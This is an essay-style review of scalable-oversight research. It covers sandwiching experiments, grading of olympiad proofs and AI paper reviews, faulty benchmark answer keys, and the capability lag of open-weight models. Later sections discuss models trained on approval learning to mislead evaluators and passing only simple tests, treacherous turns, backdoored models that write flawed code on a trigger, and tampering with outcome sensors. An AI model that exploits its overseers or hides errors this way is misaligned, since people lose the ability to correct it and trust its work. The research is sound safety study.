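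OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form *g*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*, found *g*(*x*) = 5*x* and gave it as the only solution. The answer is correct and easy to check, since 5 × 5*x* and 5*x* + 20*x* both equal 25*x*. But the hard part is showing that no other function works, and o3 considered only functions of that form, so its proof would earn little or no credit at an olympiad.

An overseer who checked only the final answer would have approved this solution. Comparing an answer with a key requires no understanding of mathematics, so software can do it. When Luong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for this comparison, it agreed with people on 98.9% of 800 solutions. As with Go, which Cotra left out, researchers learn little about weak overseers from a task that software can score.

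If the overseer has no answer key, a final-answer question mostly tests whether they can solve the problem or guess whether the model would get it right. They may never look at the argument. Many olympiad problems have no final answer, because contestants must prove a statement they are given.

Models can score much higher on short-answer problems than on proofs. GPT-5 answered 65.6% of the short-answer problems correctly but earned 20.0% of the points on the harder set of proofs. The two sets contained different problems, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a correct answer can be misleading evidence of a sound argument.

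### Graders without expertise

The studies by the teams of Ospanov, Luong and Moshkov compared models with experts or with other models. None measured how well non-experts grade proofs, or tested whether a model's help lets people grade them better. Ospanov and colleagues based their procedure on one that ends with a check by non-experts, but left out that step because the proofs were too specialised.

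No one has measured the gap between models and ordinary overseers in evaluating proofs, but it is probably large, because someone who can't follow a proof has little to judge it by except how confident it sounds. Although models lead in writing proofs, those tested so far have not outperformed trained graders at marking them.

That combination suits sandwiching despite the perfect scores. Experts who cannot solve a problem within the contest's time limit may still be able to grade a solution, especially with a reference solution and a marking scheme. They can therefore supply ground truth for proofs they could not have written, as long as their judgement is better than the model's.

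Mathematics students who have never graded would suit a first experiment as overseers, since they could follow most steps but would miss some errors. Researchers could give them proofs like those in Trojan-Bench and compare their marks with the experts' under three conditions: working alone, seeing a model's grade and reasons, and seeing arguments for two different grades. The baseline would be the model's own kappa with the experts, which is what students would get by always accepting the model's grade.

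The researchers would also have to decide who sees the marking scheme. Giving it to the students would narrow the gap between them and the model, and giving it only to the model would make part of that gap artificial. Withholding it from both would be closer to new mathematical work, which has no marking scheme. The models in Trojan-Bench also made more errors without a scheme, so the students would have more errors to catch.

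## Scientific papers and research questions

Scientists who review papers for journals and conferences have no shared marking scheme, unlike Olympiad graders, whose marks are usually similar. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same submissions, and both times one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement with human reviewers' verdicts is therefore a poor test of how well a model reviews papers.

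Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, judged reviews one criticism at a time. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, most of them from *Nature Communications*. For each, the journal had published the original reviews and the authors had posted the version that the reviewers read. Three models reviewed the same versions. They could open the supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. The researchers split the human and AI reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms, and 45 scientists from the relevant fields spent 469 hours rating them.

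### How the scientists rated each criticism

The rating had three stages, and a criticism had to pass each one to reach the next:

1. Is the criticism correct and clearly stated? Raters with any doubt were to answer no.
2. If so, does it matter? Raters could call it significant, marginal (a typo, for instance) or not worth including.
3. If it is at least marginal, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

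The composite score is the share of criticisms that are correct, significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
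| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 made incorrect criticisms nearly twice as often as the top-rated human (13.8% against 7.7%). It still scored higher on the composite because its correct criticisms were more often important. The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human. All three models are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

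The composite score favors short reviews, however. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to put the most important first, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine and could mention typos. Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the models, but leaving out weak points also raises a percentage score. The top-rated humans' criticisms earned full marks 544 times, compared with 259 times for GPT-5.2's (counting a criticism twice if two scientists rated it). The scientists judged that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human in overall quality in 48.6% of cases. An author would probably still learn more from the best human reviewer, but would find fewer unimportant points in GPT-5.2's review.

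The models' training data may also have helped them. The papers came out between 2020 and 2025, and a model trained on the published version of a paper could have used it to identify what the authors changed in response to reviewers.

### How firm the experts' ratings are

Two scientists rated 27 of the papers independently. They agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because both called most criticisms correct. Cohen's kappa, which is related to but simpler than the measure used for olympiad grades, is only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided ratings, which is 0.82.

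An average over hundreds of criticisms can be informative even if many of the individual ratings are doubtful. But an oversight experiment needs the individual ratings to be reliable, because it scores an overseer on whether they judged each criticism correctly.

Kim and colleagues also tested models as raters, and the best agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. They then built an automatic benchmark that uses a model as the rater, on which the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro comes close to the best closed models. But the automatic rater passes 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms at all three stages, whereas the scientists passed 60%. The reviews were not identical, since the researchers ran the benchmark with newer software on 78 of the papers. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that the automatic rater is far more lenient than the scientists,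 despite its similar rate of agreement.

### Why three AI reviewers are not three opinions

Journals ask several people to review a paper partly because each notices different problems. To measure how much reviewers overlap, Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in the other reviews of the same paper. They counted a pair as a match if both criticisms were the same objection to the same part of the paper. The criticisms matched in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3% from two humans and 5% from a human and an AI.

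Part of this difference comes from the length of the reviews, since AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and human reviews about nine. Two identical reviews with four criticisms each form 16 pairs of criticisms, of which four match, or 25%. With nine criticisms each, they form 81 pairs, of which nine match, or 11%. By this rough measure, the AI reviewers' 21% is close to the 25% for identical reviews, while the humans' 3% is less than a third of the corresponding 11%. The true overlap between the AI reviews is probably lower than this suggests, because one criticism can match several others.

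Each extra model on a panel therefore adds less than it appears to. A single AI reviewer made 27% of the criticisms found in a human's review. If the results of three such reviewers were statistically independent, together they would have made about 61% of the criticisms (1 − 0.73³), but the three models made only 46%. Some of the shortfall would occur with any reviewers, because some problems are hard for everyone to spot.

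Agreement among the models on such a panel is also weak evidence. Three models may raise the same objection because they all tend to ask for more documentation, whereas three people who raise it have probably each noticed the problem separately. Agreement would be even weaker evidence if models' mistakes became more alike. Three of Nvidia's proof graders, for example, all gave full marks to a proof of a false statement.

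A single AI reviewer working alongside people is more useful. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were not in the human reviews, and the scientists rated 82% of those correct. These new criticisms were less often highly significant than the ones people had also made, so the models mostly added valid but lower-priority points.

### Mistakes that specialists would not make

The scientists could add comments to their ratings, and Kim and colleagues sorted the 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviewers into 16 kinds. The most common weakness, with 54 comments, was a lack of knowledge of a field's norms. For example, a GPT-5.2 review criticized a particle physics paper for not giving enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The detail was missing, but the experiment's team at CERN keeps such material internally, and nobody in the field expects a paper to include it.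 Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the scope of the paper.

In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that a model had wrongly said something was missing from a paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the study did correct it and included an equation and several lines of explanation. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to how the agents handle long material. When an agent's context window fills up, it summarises what it has already read and can lose details it needs later.

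A non-specialist editor could catch some of these errors, for example by searching the air pollution study for the missing correction, much as Bowman's participants searched stories for quotations. But the editor could not easily find out what particle physicists normally publish, and GPT-5.2's objection is reasonable by the general standards of open science.

Kim and colleagues describe these as weaknesses that humans don't share. That seems right about field norms, since journals choose reviewers who know the field. It is less convincing about misreading, because the tally covers only AI reviewers, and the lowest-rated humans made incorrect criticisms slightly more often than any of the models.

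The models' strengths were mostly in laborious work. Scientists praised them 45 times for checking statistics and methods, and 28 times for reading the submitted code. One scientist admitted that they rarely read code because it takes so long. Some of the models' advantage therefore comes from effort, as it did in code review, and reviewers with more time could narrow it.

### GPQA and the disappearing middle

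Questions with short answers are easier to score than reviews, if the answer key is right. For some years the best-known set of hard science questions was GPQA, which contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them.

According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts answered 34% of GPQA questions correctly after an average of more than half an hour online (guessing would have scored 25%). Experts who had or were studying for a PhD in the field got 65%. Web access had almost closed the gap for people who researched law, surgery and Lojban without GPT-4's answers, but it did little for GPQA's non-experts. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on its hardest part, the 198-question GPQA Diamond, which placed it between the non-experts and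 the experts, as sandwiching requires.

Models have since passed both. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 95.45%, and 26 models score above 90%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

That 95% can't be fairly compared with the experts' 65%, because GPQA Diamond includes only questions that experts answered correctly, apart from occasional mistakes they admitted, and that most non-experts got wrong. As with the bugs in CRBugBench, people's scores depend largely on how the researchers selected the questions.

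The experts' 65% accuracy on GPQA means that up to 35% of the questions could be faulty, one of its creators explained in a post on an NYU website, because either the expert or the question's author could be wrong when they disagree. Experts admitted to a mistake in a quarter of these cases, which leaves up to 26%. The share should be much lower for GPQA Diamond, although an expert can agree with the author for the wrong reason.

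The post treats the share of sound questions as a ceiling. A model that scores above it must be matching the answer key on some faulty questions, so further gains would come largely from predicting the question writers' mistakes. This is possible because the intended answer is sometimes clear despite the mistake. For example, one question about quantum noise contained a wrong formula, but a physicist could still tell which option the writer had meant.

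### Forty-nine out of fifty

Models can guess answers on a multiple-choice test such as GPQA, and they may have seen its questions in training. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 50 theoretical physics problems whose answers, usually numbers, are easy to check and hard to guess. The problems are unpublished, which makes it less likely that models have trained on them. A leading specialist could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring areas would need considerably longer.

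Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own papers. One problem concerns a black string, an elongated relative of a black hole, in four-dimensional spacetime. An earlier paper had dealt with the five-dimensional case. To solve the new problem, someone has to

- find the earlier paper and understand its set-up
- rewrite the equations for four dimensions
- solve them numerically, taking care near the points where they break down.

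One of the earlier paper's authors needed about a day for this.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 of the 50 answers right at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Astra missed only one problem, which was to find a differential equation matching a plotted curve, and no other model solved it either. The problem's author had drawn the curve from the equation and so had information that the solver lacked. Each model attempted the full set only once, so another run might change the scores slightly.

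No other physicists attempted the problems, so the closest thing to a human score is the contributors' own solutions, several of which were wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers as errors. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle mistakes, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

The experts rechecked their work after the model had disagreed with them, and people who know what answer to expect may stop looking once they reach it. This risk is smaller here than it was for Recchia's freelancers, since a calculation leaves less room for interpretation than a legal argument. Mistakes shared by the model and the answer key are harder to rule out, because no disagreement prompted a second look. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which may have introduced such mistakes.

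Astra's score also covers only one part of research. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist has to choose a worthwhile question and turn it into a calculation before solving it. In their experience, current agents are bad at judging which problems are interesting.

### When the model is better than the answer key

An answer key works as ground truth because its author is usually more reliable than the people or models taking the test. If an answer differs from the key, we assume that the key is right. That assumption fails as the model improves, even if the key stays the same.

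Suppose the key is wrong on a fraction *k* of questions and the model on a fraction *m*, and their mistakes are independent. Leaving aside questions that both get wrong, the chance that a disagreement is the model's fault is

*m*(1 − *k*) / [*m*(1 − *k*) + *k*(1 − *m*)].

If an answer key is wrong on 5% of questions and a model is wrong on 40%, the model's errors cause 93% of the disagreements between them. If the model is also wrong on 5%, its errors and the key's each cause half. If the model is wrong on 1%, its errors cause only 16%.

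This is especially damaging for tests of whether people can catch a model's errors. Researchers who gave the last of these models 1,000 questions would find about 59 apparent errors, of which about 50 would be errors in the answer key. An overseer who correctly sided with the model on those 50 would appear to have been fooled every time.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 250 questions from four benchmarks. Automatic graders had marked all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at these questions wrong. The physicists attributed 12 of these failures to the model. In 143 cases the question or its answer key was faulty, and in the other 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader rejected P/(3√6) because the key gave the equivalent expression √6P/18.

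In some cases the calculations behind the model's answer and the answer key were both correct. A question from another benchmark, CritPt, asked for the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins but didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Rechecking the calculation would not have helped, so the physicists rewrote the question.

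A wrong key can also mislead anyone who uses it to check an argument. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked closely at 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. They then tested what a false key does to models that check other models' reasoning:

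- When seven models checked 50 sound solutions beside a false answer marked as correct, the share they judged faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly rejected cases, they placed the supposed error at a step in the middle of the argument.
- When the key endorsed the wrong conclusion of a faulty solution, the share they judged faulty fell by 66 points.

A correct answer key helped models reject solutions with wrong answers, but there was no sign that it helped with the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The models seem to have relied heavily on comparing each solution's final answer with the key. People might behave differently, but having overseers judge the argument before they see the key is a sensible precaution.

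### Finding out who is right

When a model's answer differs from the answer key, the obvious first step is for the key's author to solve the problem again, preferably by another method and without looking at the model's answer. For a problem in TheoPhysEval, this could take a specialist a day, while the model's answer cost less than $3 to produce. Comparing the two solutions and judging the first step where they differ is quicker, but the author then sees the model's reasoning and may be persuaded by it.

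Independent experts have no answer key of their own to defend, but they are expensive and scarce. GPQA paid almost $100 an hour on average, for about two hours of work per question, and spent about $120,000 in all. At that hourly rate, the 469 hours of rating in the study of AI reviewers would have cost about $47,000, even though most papers had only one rater. Money isn't always enough. Ansari and colleagues left out 14 of CritPt's 70 challenges because they lacked people with the time and expertise to check them.

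Experts may also disagree with each other, and someone then has to decide between them. To label the errors in their 237 solutions, Yeadon and colleagues collected one set of verdicts from physicists and another from a debate between two models. In 79% of cases, the two sets agreed on whether a solution contained an error. When both identified a first faulty step, it was the same step only 51% of the time. The lead researcher settled the disputes without knowing which verdict came from the physicists. This guards against bias towards either source, but the researcher also consulted newer models, so the final labels were not a purely human judgement.

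An experiment can sometimes settle whether a claim is correct without relying on anyone's authority. In one of the reviews that Kim and colleagues collected, a model objected that a paper's software would fail if two of its inputs became too similar, and supported this by running such a case and getting an error. Anyone could repeat that test in minutes, although it takes a specialist to decide whether the failure matters in practice. Other experiments need a laboratory and months of work, and nobody can yet make the measurement that would confirm or refute a projection of air pollution decades from now.

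Because each of these methods takes a lot of work, researchers need an easier way to choose which questions to examine. Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* describes one that uses the pattern of models' answers. Models that do well overall should also do better on each question, so a question on which they do worse than weaker models probably has a faulty answer key. A language model then screens the flagged questions before experts see them. The statistical test can't detect a faulty question that every model gets "wrong", because strong and weak models score the same on it.

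Disagreement between models is another useful sign of error. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), one model checked claims about heart treatment, and experts then reviewed 100 that it had accepted. Of the claims that a second model disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of claims chosen at random. The experts found only five errors, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but reviewing the disputed claims was clearly a better use of their time.

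Reviewing only the questions on which the model and the answer key disagree misses the mistakes they share. To estimate how many there are, researchers would have to pay experts to re-examine a random sample of the answers on which the two agree, and most of that money would go to confirming correct answers.

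## Which of these tasks make realistic tests of oversight

To test oversight, researchers must be able to find out who was right, but reliable answers alone don't make a good experiment. Five months after Cotra published her proposal, a follow-up listed what a sandwiching project needs:

- There must be a trustworthy metric, based on experts or some other source of ground truth.
- The model must be able to do the task better than its overseers, whether the gap is natural or induced.
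- There must be room for improvement. Simple methods, such as training the model on the overseers' ratings, should fall well short of what the model could achieve.

Room for improvement is the hardest of these to judge. A model may do badly because its overseers reward the wrong answers or because it can't do the task, and better oversight can help only in the first case. One way to check is to train one copy of the model on the overseers' ratings and another on the ground truth. If the copy trained on ground truth does much better, improved oversight could in principle recover the difference.

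The follow-up scores an example in which overseers see only about 200 tokens of a long document and the model sees all of it. The example gets five out of five for its metric, because other people can read the whole document. The model's advantage gets three, because it comes from an artificial restriction and might vanish on questions that combine several passages. Room for improvement gets two, because an off-the-shelf model might already do about as well as anyone could hope.

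### The five cases compared

The table applies these requirements to the five cases, with separate rows for Bowman's two tests and for the two kinds of scientific work.

| Task | Source of the gap | Evaluation gap measured? | Ground truth | Model's errors | Experts still ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Specialist knowledge; mostly natural | Not separately | Answer key with some faulty questions | Natural | No |
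| Timed reading (QuALITY) | Time limit; induced | Not separately | Untimed readers; reliable | Natural | Probably, against smaller models |
| Law and surgery | Professional training; natural | Not separately | Expert-checked answers; reliable on settled questions | Natural | Unclear; often not in written diagnosis |
| Code review | Volume, context and skill; natural | Yes, on short pieces of code | Planted bugs or bugs found later; incomplete | Planted and natural | Untested for developers who know the codebase |
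| Olympiad proofs | Mathematical skill; natural | Only against trained graders, who did slightly better | Expert grades; fairly reliable with a marking scheme | Planted in Trojan-Bench, natural elsewhere | At grading, against the models tested; not at writing |
| Paper reviews | Specialist knowledge and effort; natural | Only against expert reviewers, with mixed results | Specialists' ratings; weak for single criticisms | Natural | Roughly level |
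| Research questions | Specialist knowledge; natural | No | Answer keys, sometimes less reliable than the model | Natural but rare | Not on well-defined problems |

Few of these studies measured an evaluation gap, partly because so many used multiple-choice questions. Answering and judging are almost the same task on such questions, because anyone who knows the right option also knows whether the model chose it. Judging can still be easier, since a person who couldn't have found the answer may recognise a good argument for it.

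Code review comes closest to meeting all the requirements. The contractors whom CriticGPT outperformed were real overseers, some of the errors occurred naturally, and a reviewer who doubts a comment can often test it by running the code. The gap between people and models varies with the kind of bug. When Yang and colleagues compared the bugs each caught, people did relatively well on code that would be hard to maintain but relatively badly on severe bugs and on faults that made software unreliable. An experiment that needs a wide gap should probably concentrate on those last two kinds.

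Olympiad proofs have a better metric, but few people ever have to check such proofs. Researchers could make the metric even more reliable by marking proofs only as right or wrong. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement between graders in competitions that mark this way. However, researchers would lose the partial marks that distinguish a proof with a small gap from a worthless argument.

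AI reviews of papers, by contrast, already need oversight. Kim and colleagues report that AAAI, a large AI conference, had AI review all 22,977 submissions to the main track of its 2026 meeting. But specialists agree too little about individual criticisms for an experimenter to be confident that an editor was wrong to accept one. The experimenter could still score editors' judgements on the criticisms where several specialists agree, although these may be easier to judge.

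MMLU and well-defined research questions now make poor tests of oversight, because models make few errors for overseers to catch and the answer keys contain errors too. Tasks in law and surgery are still usable with lay overseers, provided that experts can still determine the correct answers.

### When models pass the experts

A domain can still qualify after a model does the task better than every expert, because experts who can no longer match the model may still judge its work reliably, as olympiad graders seem to. Sandwiching fails when the experts can't judge the work reliably, or when the model makes so few mistakes that the experts' own errors far outnumber the model's. Researchers then need ground truth that doesn't depend on an expert being better than the model at the moment of judging.

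**Bugs found later.** Bugs that nobody noticed on first reading can come to light later. Many older code review benchmarks scored models by whether they repeated human reviewers' comments, which penalises a model for finding a real bug that the reviewers missed. Yang and colleagues avoided this by using bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. But they checked only 40 tasks by hand, so the true share of valid tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 97%.

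The choice of bugs also matters. Opus 5 found 72% of the bugs in CRBugBench, but the strongest AI agent in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which also tests whether reviewers find known defects in old pull requests, found only about a third. Both figures can be correct, because the benchmarks differ in their bugs and scoring, and perhaps in the models they tested, but neither measures how well models review code in general.

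**Planted errors.** Whoever plants an error knows where it is, and planting one usually takes less skill than finding one. Models can do much of the planting. In small trials by Ospanov's team, a model planted the errors, and experts agreed most with the intended grades when the model could revise its work for up to five rounds. They agreed less when it was allowed seven or nine. But planted errors may differ from those a model makes by itself, as they did in the CriticGPT study. People also can't plant errors that depend on ideas they don't understand.

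Formal proof checkers such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle check every step of a proof written in a formal language. An experimenter could ask overseers to judge a proof in ordinary language, then use a formal version to check their judgments. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and failing to formalise a proof doesn't show that it is wrong.

**Outcomes.** In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra describes a model that picks stocks better than any analyst. Researchers could wait a year, see which shares rose, and use that hindsight to train a second model to compare with the first. This is slow, and it would take many predictions because luck affects each one. Cotra thought using outcomes was reasonable for research but was wary of relying on them to train much stronger models, which might tamper with the cameras and sensors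 that measure the results.

She also suggested keeping the sandwich setup but giving both the analysts and the ordinary people the best available AI tools. Each group would then train its own model. If the tools worked well enough, the analysts' expertise should hardly matter and the two models should behave alike. But an assistant with a blind spot could mislead both groups in the same way, so agreement between the models would be only modest evidence that either was right.

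None of these substitutes helps when competent people disagree about what a good answer is. One critic of sandwiching imagined paid raters who oppose abortion and experts who support it. A method that led the raters to produce the experts' answers would not obviously be an improvement. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that such disagreements matter less than the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what even one person wants. An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing tasks with widely shared standards, such as medical advice, but will then learn little about disputes over values.

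### Training a model against its overseer

Wentworth's more basic worry was that people reward what looks good to them. He thought any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback was doomed, and perhaps harmful, because work optimised to look good to raters would also look good to investors. Sandwiching addresses this only if the experts and their data stay out of training. A company that trained a model on doctors' answers might get better medical advice, but it would learn nothing about supervising a model that knows more than any doctor. Cotra agreed and said she should have stressed the point more.

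Even with that rule, Wentworth put the chance at 80% that sandwiching has no general solution without major conceptual progress. He compared the problem to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract, where the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. He expected them to produce a worse contract than an owner who was also a legal expert, even though people have had centuries to solve that problem.

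One reply was that the owner might do just as well after studying the relevant law for a year. That much study is impractical in ordinary business, but AI systems might be able to supply the equivalent thought. Another reply was that few people had yet worked on sandwiching, so nobody knew how hard it was.

Wen and colleagues tried to observe Wentworth's problem in ordinary training with their experiment, in which approval rose but correctness barely changed. The human evaluators judged only the results, while the reward during training came from automatic stand-ins for human judgement. For reading questions, these were models that predicted people's ratings, and for programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests.

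On one programming problem, the model's solution passed 58.3% of the full set of tests before training and only 26.8% after, yet the later solution passed every test the evaluators wrote. The trained models' faulty programs were also harder to read. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

The reading results now look doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and reran one of the two reading set-ups. They found that the software had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that supplied the reward never received the story. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever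 the question.

Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and supplied the full story during both training and scoring. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen's team defended the set-up in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argued that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitated hurried people who can't check a long source. Their reply justifies the reward model better than it justifies the shortened stories. Hurried raters are realistic, but a model that hasn't seen the relevant passage can't learn to answer correctly, however good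 its overseer. The reading experiments therefore left the model little room to improve, and can't show that a model able to learn the truth would have learned to mislead instead.

The critique also has gaps, because its researchers didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. They found that the software had also shortened roughly a third of the programming problems, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence, although it comes from one small model and ten student evaluators.

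The dispute is about what happens when a model trains against an overseer. The freelancers in Recchia's study, the physicians in Chanda's and the developers in Tufano's had an easier problem, because they judged fixed outputs that no training process had selected for passing their review.

To see why this matters, suppose that 90% of a model's wrong answers contain an obvious error, and that an overseer approves only 5% of those. The other 10% contain a subtle error, and the overseer approves 80% of them. Overall, the overseer approves

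(0.90 × 5%) + (0.10 × 80%) = 12.5%

of wrong answers. Now suppose that training on the overseer's approval removes the obvious errors but leaves the model wrong just as often, so that every remaining error is subtle. The overseer now approves 80% of wrong answers, without having become any worse at judging.

Tests on fixed outputs are still a sensible first step, because an overseer who misses ordinary mistakes will probably miss the ones that training favours. But doing well on them doesn't guarantee that the overseer's ratings are safe to train on. To find out, researchers have to train a model on those ratings, keep the ground truth out of training, and track approval and correctness separately. If approval keeps rising while correctness stalls, the model is probably learning to exploit the overseer. Training a second copy on the ground truth would show whether the model could have learned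 to answer correctly.

### Missing facts and missing understanding

An overseer may miss an error because they lack a fact or because they can't follow the argument. The readers in Bowman's study were in a hurry and lacked facts that a genuine quotation could supply. Someone who reads every line of a flawed proof and still accepts it needs help following the argument.

Overseers of much more capable models will probably lack understanding as well as facts, because such models may use concepts that no person has. Experiments that only withhold facts from the overseer, as some tests of debate did, could therefore favour methods that supply those facts without helping the overseer understand them.

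Even a natural gap between a model and its overseers can come largely from missing information. Web searches almost closed the gap on law, surgery and Lojban, so much of what people lacked there was information they could look up. Searching helped GPQA's non-experts little, which suggests that they also lacked understanding. Proofs are the clearest case of a gap in understanding, because a complete proof sets out its whole argument on the page, although a reader may still need to know the theorems it uses.

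The difference between lacking understanding and lacking facts or time is partly one of degree. Much of an expert's understanding comes from years of connecting facts, and a non-expert might acquire it given long enough. Many real overseers also lack facts or time, so a method that supplies those would be useful even if it didn't improve their understanding. Researchers can separate the two problems by giving overseers ample time and information, as with code reviewers. If the model still outperforms them, the task is a better test of methods meant for models that people can't fully follow.

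### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

The natural errors in these experiments look like mistakes by models that were trying to answer correctly. A model that misled people on purpose could choose errors its overseer was unlikely to notice and give consistent answers under questioning. It might also behave well until it no longer expected anyone to check, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn.

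Experimenters can imitate deception by telling a model to argue for a wrong answer or by training it to misbehave, but the imitation may not resemble real deception. Wen's team tested a detector based on a model's internal activity. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the team's own models, which nobody had told to mislead. A method that catches honest mistakes could also fail against a model that hides them.

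Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, saw some value in testing whether a system fools people who are easy to fool, while people who are harder to fool check its answers. But he said the system must not be capable enough to anticipate the second group, and researchers must not try too many times. Sandwiching involves revising the technique and repeating the test, so after enough attempts researchers might settle on a technique whose failures the experts also happen to miss.

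Cotra accepted that her proposal did not directly address treachery, and she was unsure how much it would help. She argued, however, that smaller acts of treachery would probably come before a catastrophic one. Researchers used to working with models that outperform their overseers could look for tasks where such behaviour is likely, and study it while the models are still too weak to do great harm. She knew of no equally practical line of research that addressed the problem directly.

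She also argued that deliberate deception is only part of the danger. A model that isn't trying to deceive anyone can still do damage if its overseers keep rewarding wrong answers, and researchers can study that failure with models that make honest mistakes.

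## What open-weight models can support

Researchers who want to train a model against an overseer's ratings, or build one that misleads on purpose, usually need to change the model itself. They can do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed, so customers can send them requests but cannot download them.

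### Three to eight months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached an open-weight model's current score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A single date can mislead, since Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and its lag will grow every day until someone releases a better open model.

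Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, avoided this problem by averaging the lag over every day from January to late May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open one. The average lag was four months, up from three in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. It rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's.

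Government testers have mostly found longer lags. In April, CAISI, a US testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3.

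The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. The longer lag is probably the better guide for oversight experiments, because researchers try to use questions that the model has not seen.

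### The lag beside the lead over overseers

These indices don't include people, but Epoch AI's includes several models that researchers have compared with people. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 122, and people in Recchia's study needed to search the web to come close to matching it. GPT-5-mini, which beat the majority vote of Xu's participants by 19 points, scores 146. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152.

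That open model is therefore about 30 points above the GPT-4 version, while the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points that spring. This lag hardly matters when the overseers are laypeople, but it might when they are experts. GPT-5.2's criticisms of scientific papers scored higher than those of the top-rated human reviewers. It is at 154, slightly above Kimi K2.6, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

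We can't predict how a model will do on a particular task from an index of general ability. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which six models attempted 11 pieces of Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. No model reliably met the institute's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those. The open-weight models' lead over an overseer may be much smaller on long pieces of work than on exam questions.

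### Scores on the five cases

Where open-weight and closed models have taken the same test, the open ones have often come close.

| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
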